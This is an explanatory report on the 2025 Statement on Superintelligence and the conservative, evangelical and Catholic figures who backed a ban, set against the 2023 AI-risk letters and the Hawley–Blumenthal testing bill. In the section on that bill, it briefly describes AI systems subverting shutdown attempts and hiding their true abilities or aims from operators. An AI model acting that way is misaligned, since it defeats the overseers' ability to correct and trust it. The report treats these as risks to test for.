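# Conservative, populist and religious support for banning superintelligence in 2025

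## What did the 2025 Statement ask for, and how did its signatories differ from those of 2023?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (the 2025 Statement) is a thirty-word open letter calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories included computer scientists, Nobel laureates, actors, a retired admiral and a former Democratic national security adviser, as well as the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. Few conservative or religious figures like these had signed the two best-known letters on AI risk, both from the spring of 2023.

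### Terms and groups

The people who want to ban superintelligence do not all define it in the same words. In the Statement's preamble, the institute refers to systems that can outperform humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, refers to "most cognitive tasks", though it is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after the event. The organisers told TIME that they meant a system able to surpass people at all useful tasks. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) makes the comparison with "the entirety of humanity", which could mean humanity working together, a much higher bar than beating each person individually. Anyone drafting a law would have to choose a definition, since a system could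 meet the lowest of these bars well before the highest.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a capable human can. Most people in the field see it as the step before superintelligence, but people use the term loosely. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) described AGI as "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, signed the 2025 Statement, but his supporting comment was entirely about AGI. The organisers thought superintelligence might arrive within one or two years, while Nolan found experts who doubted that current technology could reach it at all.

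The populist right is the part of the American right that sets ordinary citizens against elites, who in disputes over AI are mainly technology billionaires. Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, belongs to it. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want companies to build AI fast and under few rules. Both camps support Trump, so a dispute over superintelligence divides his coalition. According to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Trump's White House staff had sought to reduce limits on AI development, while the organisers of the Statement hoped to appeal to his movement.

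AI safety advocates are people and groups mainly concerned that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute is one of these groups. It was founded in 2014, and its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, now its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, is executive director. The institute employs more than 35 people full time in the United States and Europe and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. Besides its work on superintelligence, it has programmes on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and its staff have supported the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons.

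### The text, clause by clause

The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A prohibition is stronger than a pause, and banning development covers more than banning sale or release. Read plainly, the ban would stop a company from building such a system even for its own use, but everything short of superintelligence would stay legal. The preamble opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and in the press release Hardin recommends controllable tools for medicine, energy and education as the alternative.

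The next words, "not lifted before there is", make the prohibition conditional. It has no end date and stays in force until both conditions are met, and the burden of proving that they are falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Read strictly, the sentence does not commit signatories to lifting the ban even then, so people with quite different aims could sign it. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wrote about what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry wrote that there was "simply no need" to reach for it.

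The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Because of the words "will be done", scientists would have to agree that developers will in fact build superintelligence safely, so they would have to predict how companies and governments will act as well as assess the technology. They would also have to agree that it will be controllable, so a benign system that nobody could switch off would presumably fail the condition. Bengio's own standard is that AI systems be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the danger comes from the system's aims or from a malicious user. In October 2025 experts did not agree on whether anyone would ever build superintelligence, let alone how to do so safely.

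The second condition, "strong public buy-in", is political. Public opposition would keep the prohibition in place even if every specialist declared a design safe. The institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement to show that this buy-in did not exist.

The Statement contains no enforcement provisions and names no government, agency or treaty, although Aguirre told TIME that companies in both America and China were racing to be first, and a ban in one country would not bind developers in the other. It also sets no threshold that an inspector could apply. The term "superintelligence" describes what a finished system can do, but a ban on development has to take effect before anyone finishes one. Regulators would need an advance indicator, such as the amount of computation used in training, and the Statement does not include one. A company could mistakenly, but in good faith, maintain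 that its next model would fall short of the definition.

The Statement also leaves unclear who would decide that its conditions hold. An academy of sciences, a United Nations panel and the US Congress might each claim the right to announce a scientific consensus. The Statement does not specify which public must consent, or whether a poll, an election or a referendum would measure that consent.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. TIME reported that the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a diverse set of signatories, and Aguirre said separately that real change would need regulation. The Statement's immediate purpose, according to the preamble, was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people who hold this view also learn that others hold it. Aguirre told TIME that people were not "feeling free to state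 their beliefs out loud". Tegmark told CBS News that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. Signing the Statement is therefore good evidence that someone rejects the race to superintelligence, but it doesn't reliably show which law they would vote for.

One signatory, Stuart Russell, disputed that the Statement was a ban. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," wrote Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, by its own developers' account, might well cause human extinction. His reading fits the first condition, on safety. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until trials show that it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. His reading fits the second condition badly, because no safety test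 can establish public consent. The institute's leaders also called the proposal a ban. Tegmark said at the launch that "experts want to ban it", and the Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Russell is right that the prohibition could be lifted, but it would be a ban until the conditions were met.

### The two letters of 2023

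The Future of Life Institute had made a far more detailed request two years earlier. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The document also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

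This letter set a measurable limit, which the 2025 Statement lacks. When critics objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, the institute's staff answered that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above a set amount of computation. Having a measurable limit did not help much. None of the major AI companies stopped, and Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, as CBS News recalled.

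On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask anyone to stop anything, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

In the 2025 Statement, the Future of Life Institute kept the demand for a halt from its 2023 open letter but dropped the six-month limit. It kept the text short, like the extinction statement, and apparently borrowed some of that statement's phrasing. The Center for AI Safety had also offered a "succinct" text meant to "create common knowledge" of concern among experts and public figures.

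| | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Main types of signatory | AI researchers, other academics, technology founders and executives | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, other academics | AI scientists, former officials, business leaders, artists, commentators, faith leaders |
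| Conservatives or clergy | A handful among the early names | None among the first fifty names | Yes, and the organisers publicised them |

### Who signed

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, described the March 2023 signatories as Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and "a bunch of other tech luminaries". The institute's figures mostly support that description, as more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by 31 March. The *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy of about 1,340 early names, also includes some conservative and religious figures: Emily Jashinsky, a host of the conservative Federalist Radio Hour; Philip Larrey, a Catholic priest whose entry mentions only that he chairs the Humanity 2.0 Foundation; and Losang Gendun, a Buddhist teacher. Any single early name might not be genuine, because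 the institute admitted that people had maliciously added other people's names after the letter leaked. Even if all three are genuine, they are three among more than a thousand, and the organisers did not draw attention to them.

The May 2023 signatories were closer to the AI industry. Twenty of the first fifty then worked for companies developing AI. The organisers highlighted politicians including Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted another, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The first fifty signatories include climate scholars and arms control specialists, but no clergy or conservative commentators.

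The scientists who signed in 2025 were largely the same as in 2023. Bengio and Russell signed all three documents. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed the second and third, and Wozniak the first and third. The main change was among the other signatories, who now included conservatives, religious leaders and, by the institute's count, seven former members of Congress from both parties. Tegmark told CBS News that earlier disputes had been "mostly the nerds versus the nerds". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a list of its own, called the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

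The reported totals depend on when they were counted. On the day of the launch, TIME reported more than 700 signatories, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported more than 800, and Nolan reported more than 1,000, probably because names were still arriving. The count had passed 15,000 by that evening, and the October newsletter put it at almost 65,000. An undated count on the Statement's own website was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 on another page, which is probably a later count because the page also lists a declaration from March 2026. The March 2023 letter has 31,810 signatories. Anyone could sign either letter online, so these figures measure the reach of each campaign better than they measure the breadth of the alliance behind it.

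The 2025 Statement drew support from the right but not from the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all endorsed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which required nothing of their companies. None of them appears among the notable signatories the institute listed in 2025, when the request was to give up a goal that several of their companies were openly pursuing. Some AI company employees did sign, including Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who was on the list at the launch. By the end of October the institute could also cite researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers and told CBS News that he had not expected them to sign.

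## Which conservatives, clergy and Republican politicians backed a ban, and which wanted less?

The conservatives and religious leaders who backed a ban on superintelligence in 2025 included two broadcasters, three clergymen, a former Pentagon official and a psychology professor. None of them held elected office. The Republican politicians who criticised AI companies that year wanted milder measures, such as government testing of new models, protection for children, or freedom for states to pass their own AI laws.

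The table places each person under the most far-reaching measure he or she publicly supported in 2025.

| Position in 2025 | Person | Role at the time | Whom they could speak for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the conditional prohibition | Steve Bannon | Host of the *War Room* podcast, formerly Trump's chief strategist | Part of Trump's populist base |
| | Glenn Beck | Radio host and founder of Blaze Media | His conservative audience |
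| | Johnnie Moore | Evangelical leader and early Trump adviser | Himself, with ties to Trump's evangelical supporters |
| | Walter Kim | President of the National Association of Evangelicals | An association of churches, though his signature did not bind them |
| | Paolo Benanti | Franciscan friar and papal adviser on AI | Himself, since an adviser cannot commit the pope |
| | Mark Beall | Former Defense Department official working on AI policy | Himself |
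| Called for a halt in his own words | Geoffrey Miller | Psychology professor at the University of New Mexico | Himself |
| Wanted testing, liability or state powers, but no ban | Josh Hawley | Republican senator from Missouri | His voters |
| | Marjorie Taylor Greene | Republican congresswoman from Georgia | Her voters |
| | Ron DeSantis | Republican governor of Florida | His state's government |
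| | Mike Davis | Head of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group | His group |
| Criticised AI companies without a policy | Various speakers at the National Conservatism Conference | Activists and writers | Themselves |

### The signatories

Bannon was attacking AI developers months before he signed the Statement in October. In June, Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) quoted him calling them "the most irresponsible people" and accusing them of chasing eternal life, money and power. "It must be stopped," he added, but he didn't name a law that would stop it. The Statement was a much more specific demand.

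Bannon's requests to the government were milder than the text he had signed. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported that in November 2025 he argued on his podcast for sensible regulation and complained that someone seeking a licence to do nails on Capitol Hill faced more rules than the AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before their release. Someone can want both a ban on superintelligence and tests for today's models, but the request for testing is probably the better guide to what Bannon would press Congress to pass.

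Neither Bannon nor Beck supplied a supporting comment in the institute's press release, and neither immediately answered a reporter's request for one, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The newspaper took Bannon's support as a sign of "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right". Two broadcasters' signatures do not show what their audiences think, so the newspaper was right to include "potentially".

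Hardin quotes three other signatories who did explain their reasons. Moore went further than the Statement, calling the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". A scientific consensus on safety would answer his objection about danger, but not obviously his objections that it is immoral and unnecessary. Kim was more cautious, warning against a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that good enough parameters might satisfy him. Beall objected to superintelligence "without proper safeguards". Kim's and Beall's comments alone would fit strict regulation as well as a ban, but by signing the Statement they backed a prohibition.

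In testimony to a House committee in June 2025, Beall (2025) argued that the United States was in two AI races with China: a familiar competition for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Someone who accepts that distinction can want America to beat China in the first race and still oppose anyone building superintelligence.

Of the religious signatories, Moore had the closest links to the president. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described him as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and treated his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. The article disclosed that Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute. Moore's signature can show that the idea had reached Trump's religious allies,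 but not how many of them supported it.

Kim was the only one of the six who led a large membership body. His association includes dozens of evangelical denominations, so his signature carries more institutional weight than Moore's, but it doesn't show that the member churches supported a ban. Benanti advised the pope on AI, and his support shows that a prominent Catholic expert found a ban acceptable, though it did not make a ban Catholic Church teaching.

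### A call to stop, and critics without a policy

Geoffrey Miller gave a talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the September 2025 National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual meeting of nationalist conservatives. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, he wrote that "stopping the reckless development" of advanced AI agents should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". He included AGI among these systems, so his target was wider than the Statement's. The word "reckless" leaves open whether he would accept careful development, although his talk's title suggests that he would not for superintelligence.

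Miller's speech is weak evidence of what conservatives already believed, because he was bringing the argument to the conference from outside. He said he was trying to raise awareness of AI risk among conservatives, and he complained that AI safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring potential allies on the right.

Even so, he found a receptive crowd. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a post that reproduces a news report from the event, describes Miller urging populists to wage a "holy war" against AI developers. The title suggests that other speakers were also hostile to AI, but that doesn't mean they supported a ban. Speakers who condemn the motives of AI executives may want a ban, a tax, an age limit or different executives, and they can't be counted as supporters of a ban until they say which. Some speakers were not hostile. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology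 officer of the data company Palantir, praised technology founders as heroes in his speech.

The Statement's website could also mislead readers about who supported a ban, because it includes comments from Elon Musk and David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* pointed out that neither signed. A week before the launch, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI's risks. People can agree that superintelligence would be dangerous and still want their own country or company to build it.

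### Did any Republican politician endorse a ban?

Some former Republican politicians backed a ban, but their names are hard to establish. The Future of Life Institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories but did not name them. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the ten people at the top of the Statement's website, and the only former member of Congress among them is Joe Crowley, a Democrat from New York. If Crowley was one of the seven, between one and six of the others were Republicans. Without their names, it is impossible to know how senior they had been or whether they had any standing with Trump's supporters. Former members also risk much less than serving ones, because they no longer have a seat to lose or a vote to cast.

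Some serving politicians also signed, but those mentioned in press reports came from Europe. Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* mentioned several British and European parliamentarians alongside the former members of Congress. Thezvi's list of comments by signatories includes one serving American, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, who asked developers and policymakers only to "consider the potential danger" of superintelligence.

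No serving Republican governor or member of Congress appears among the signatories the institute publicised. The full list ran to tens of thousands of names, so it might include a little-known politician from either group. But the organisers were trying to reach Trump's movement and would have had good reason to publicise a Republican senator's signature.

Later coverage also suggests that no leading Republican campaigned for a ban in 2025. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, though Axios may not have been counting politicians who had only signed a conditional statement.

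Senator Josh Hawley proposed much less than a ban in his NatCon speech, though he may be the Republican most easily mistaken for a supporter of one. The speech, which his office excerpted in *ICYMI* (2025), attacked transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their present biological limits. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he told the conference. But he called only for "rigorous technical standards" to stop chatbots from having inappropriate or harmful conversations with minors, and for Congress to "think seriously" about checking users' ages. He compared AI with driving and drinking, which the law forbids to children and permits to adults, an approach that would keep AI on the market.

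Marjorie Taylor Greene wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI. When Republican leaders in Congress tried in November 2025 to block state AI laws, she wrote on X that "there should not be a moratorium" on the states. Mike Davis had fought an earlier attempt that summer. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes him phoning Bannon to ask for an hour of *War Room* to rally listeners against it. Preserving state powers would allow a state to restrict AI, but it does not commit anyone to a ban, and one state could not stop a company from training a model in another.

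Ron DeSantis took a similar line, arguing on X in November 2025 that stripping states of their power to regulate AI would amount to a subsidy for Big Tech. In March 2026 he worked with the Future of Life Institute on a project to address harm from AI companion apps. According to a notice beside Hardin's press release, state agencies were to help produce a training course for crisis counsellors and a form on which Floridians could report such harm. The project did not involve the institute's best-known demand, a ban on superintelligence.

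### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senator Josh Hawley went beyond child safety in one proposal. On 29 September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest AI systems to submit to government testing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley complained that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The bill is the most detailed evidence of what a Republican critic of the industry was willing to put into law that year.

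The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers systems trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. This gives inspectors something to measure, which the Statement does not. But a developer who found a way to build a very capable system with less computation would fall outside the law. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

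Developers above the threshold would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and give it any material it needed on request. That could include a system's code, its training data and its weights, the numerical values set during training that largely determine what a model can do. The department could also demand details of the training process and the model's design. Disclosure would be a heavy burden, because these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

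Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to set up a programme offering classified tests, including attacks by "red teams" with the skills of sophisticated criminals or spies. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. The testers would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of harm, from use by a foreign adversary to damage to the labour market. Two harms on the list, loss of control and "scheming behavior", come from the concerns of AI safety advocates. Loss of control would occur, for example, if a system subverted an attempt to shut it down. Scheming covers a system that hides its true abilities or aims from its operators. The developer would then receive a formal report.

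Under the bill, a company that refused to take part, or that released a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Refusing would also make it illegal to release the system.

However, the bill does not require models to pass the tests. Once a developer has joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for, the bill allows it to deploy its model, even if the testers conclude that the model is likely to escape human control. The department could recommend ways to contain the system, but the bill gives it no power to block the release.

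The restriction on deployment also doesn't cover a company's internal work. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, by selling it, releasing it or publishing it for anyone to download. A company could train a superintelligence and use it in its own laboratories without deploying it. It would still have to give the department information, because the duty to participate covers developers who have taken steps to begin a training run. Under the Statement, however, the training itself would be illegal.

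The bill does treat superintelligence as a serious possibility. It defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance in most areas, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. This sets a lower bar for capability than the Statement does, but the bill doesn't prohibit systems that meet the definition. It asks the department to work out options for "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including nationalisation. That process could lead to a ban or to a government project to build superintelligence.

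The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the Statement's prohibition has no end date.

Advocates of a ban could still welcome the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), one of its staff called the bill "an exciting step" and saw only a handful of small problems. The bill appealed to them because it would create an institution able to track what developers were doing, which any later ban would need. That institution would be just as useful to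 a senator who wanted to go no further than testing, so support for the bill does not show who would vote for a ban.

The U.S. Congress had not enacted the bill by February 2026. That September, Sanders and Casar summarized their own proposal in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Unlike the earlier bill, theirs would be a real statutory ban, barring any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence even if they cooperated fully with the government.

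## How did populist media figures come to oppose superintelligence?

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck came to support the 2025 Statement in different ways. Bannon began in early 2021 by attacking transhumanism as the creed of a wealthy elite, and he made AI one of his main subjects after technology billionaires gained influence over Trump. Beck had been telling his audience about superintelligence since at least 2012, but a book he published that year described it as unstoppable. In 2025, Bannon and other populists fought the tech right over state AI laws, and that fight was still going on at the end of the year.

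### Beck's early warnings

Glenn Beck interviewed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting technology, on CNN Headline News in May 2008. According to *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2012), he had Kurzweil on his show again in November 2012. Kurzweil expects a "singularity" around 2045, when technology will change so fast that it irreversibly alters human life, and people will start to augment their minds with machines.

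Glenn Beck's June 2012 book *Cowards* ends with a chapter on a related idea, the intelligence explosion. An AI that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier, until the system was smarter than all of humanity combined. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a post on a forum used by AI safety advocates, reproduces the chapter. In the chapter, Beck warned that "every kind of AI we know how to build today" would have different goals from ours, and that people could no more negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees can negotiate with people. He recommended the work of the Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, and cited its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also quoted Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

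In 2012, Beck was already presenting much of the technical case behind the 2025 Statement, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that readers should prepare for superintelligence and welcome it. "The intelligence explosion is coming so long as science itself continues," the chapter reads. The chapter predicts that politicians and executives will resist it to protect their own power.

A commenter on the post noted that Beck openly uses ghostwriters, so the citations are weak evidence of what he had read. But Beck kept returning to the subject. In a later broadcast, which TheBlaze's *Listen* summarises, he urged his audience to read James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about losing control of AI, and said the technology "may mean the end of humans".

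### *War Room* takes up transhumanism

Bannon came to AI through transhumanism. He discussed it on at least four editions of his podcast in February 2021, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* (2021). He called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite" and accused its followers of wanting eternal life. He also promised to connect it to the theory that the coronavirus came from experiments in a Wuhan laboratory. One guest, Andrew Torba, who runs the social network Gab, claimed that Silicon Valley's elites wanted to put chips in people's brains. Media Matters is a liberal watchdog and was plainly trying to discredit Bannon, but it backed its quotations with dated recordings.

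These programmes dealt more with gene editing, implants and the pursuit of immortality than with AI. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until almost two years later.

Joe Allen, who had studied religion and science at university, turned the theme into a regular feature. Bannon liked an article Allen had written for *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, about people who hope to upload their minds to computers. In an April 2023 interview with Hearts of Oak (2023), a British podcast, Allen recalled that Bannon offered him a job on the day of his first appearance. He became *War Room*'s transhumanism editor. Allen loosely dated this to about two years earlier, in the spring of 2021, so Bannon probably hired him to develop an interest Bannon already had.

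Allen told the podcast that AI was the most relevant transhumanist technology. He worried that its enthusiasts were treating it as a god, that children would grow up depending on it, and that it was already destroying jobs, from copywriting to law. His book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, with a foreword by Bannon, came out later that year.

Allen was not yet an ally of the people calling for a halt when the interview took place, three weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. He thought the public should listen to warnings of human extinction, as it had to warnings about the atom bomb. But he said these warnings distracted people from nearer dangers, such as mass surveillance and indoctrination. He also described Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and the institute's Max Tegmark as more or less transhumanists. Two and a half years later, Bannon signed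 a statement that Tegmark had helped to organise.

### Bannon against Musk

In late December 2024 Musk said he would "go to war" to defend H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Bannon thought the visas were unfair to American workers and called Musk "evil", as Inskeep (2025) reported the following month in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*. Trump took Musk's side on the visas.

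Bannon soon brought the older theme of men who want to be gods into the quarrel. When Billot (2025) visited him in February, he said that Musk wanted to "impose his freak experiments and play-act as God". By June he was naming Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and had called on Trump to nationalise SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but thought he was speaking much more literally when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

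### The moratorium on state AI laws

By then Bannon's side was also fighting a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives had passed in May 2025 as part of Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to override state laws. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the moratorium would have removed most of the rules that AI companies faced or expected to face and put little in their place.

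Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and objected to the moratorium only afterwards. "This moratorium is not what President Trump ran on," she told Salon, calling it a "poison pill". She hoped the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, would throw it out as unrelated to federal spending. Senate Republicans instead softened the provision, so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, opposed it, and Mike Davis and Bannon rallied *War Room*'s listeners against it.

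Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had backed the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates how many Republicans objected to preemption. Some of the 99 must have been content with the provision until they saw that it would fail. Republican leaders tried again within five months, which they would hardly have done if 99 senators had firmly opposed the idea.

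The moratorium did not mention superintelligence, but it gave critics of AI on the right a shared opponent and, in July, a victory.

### From Grok 4 to the Statement

On 9 July Musk's company xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and Beck told his audience that this was no ordinary product launch. He explained the difference between today's AI, AGI and superintelligence, and warned that the step from AGI to superintelligence "could be overnight". "This is the last year that we have before things get really weird," he said, according to TheBlaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). A copy of the article is among the papers of a House hearing held on 16 July.

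Beck's evidence was weak. He said that Grok 4 scored 100% on any test in any field, but in the same broadcast he cited its score of 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure progress towards AGI. He seems to have been sincerely alarmed, but he repeated the developer's boasts without checking them. He also treated Musk as sharing his worry, agreeing that the technology was "terrifying". At that point Beck was asking people to pay attention and had not called for a ban.

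The National Conservatism Conference, held in Washington in early September, brought many of the critics together. Rachel Bovard, one of its organisers, said in the opening speech that there was "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". Bannon denounced AI from the main stage, and Hawley gave his speech against transhumanism on 4 September. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* describes two smaller sessions on AI. Geoffrey Miller spoke at one. The other, on technology and the family, included two campaigners for children's safety online, Michael Toscano and Clare Morell, along with Tim Estes, who runs an AI company for children, and Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball spoke as an optimist but cautioned that "a tiny error could send us down a deeply wrong path".

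On the day of Hawley's speech, Trump hosted about two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House, a few blocks away. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat beside him, and Altman thanked him for being a "pro-business, pro-innovation president". The dinner gave populists clear evidence that the president was listening to technology leaders.

The speakers at the conference were more united against transhumanism than against AI. According to TheBlaze's *Silicon Rebellion*, Bovard said that conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch" and wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI.

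That same month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. Soares took the argument to conservatives when two of The American Conservative's staff interviewed him about the book on the magazine's *TAC Right Now*.

Beck signed the Statement in October and interviewed Tegmark a few hours after its release. *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, a transcript of the conversation, shows how far he had moved since 2012. He repeatedly asked how anyone could stop superintelligence. Tegmark replied that AI companies wanted the public to think it was unstoppable, and that governments had kept human cloning from becoming an industry. Beck ended by telling listeners that "it has to stop", reading them the full Statement and urging them to sign. He still described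 AI as nothing to fear as long as people remained its masters. He didn't say what had changed his mind since the book, though Tegmark's reply directly answered the book's claim that nobody could hold the technology back.

Beck was surprised by some of his fellow signatories, and found it "mind-boggling" that the historian Yuval Noah Harari was among them. Bannon had less reason to be surprised, because in February 2021 he had recommended Harari's *Homo Deus* as an "absolutely brilliant" guide to the transhumanism he was attacking.

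### The second attempt and Trump's order

Bannon kept up his attacks after signing. On 6 November he mocked the AI industry's "boy geniuses" and complained that the country had bet its economy on them (Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”*, 2025). He devoted an entire episode to the dangers of AI that month. *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) quotes him telling listeners that the companies wanted their productivity "until they get the robots" and would then throw them away.

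In the same month, supporters of preemption tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Republicans including Greene and Ron DeSantis objected, and the attempt failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 8 December he wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook" if America was to keep its lead in AI, and complained that companies could not be expected to seek approval from fifty states. The Washington Examiner's *Trump pushes through on national AI order despite GOP resistance* describes the resistance he met from his own supporters. On 11 December he signed an executive order that required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would override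 state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

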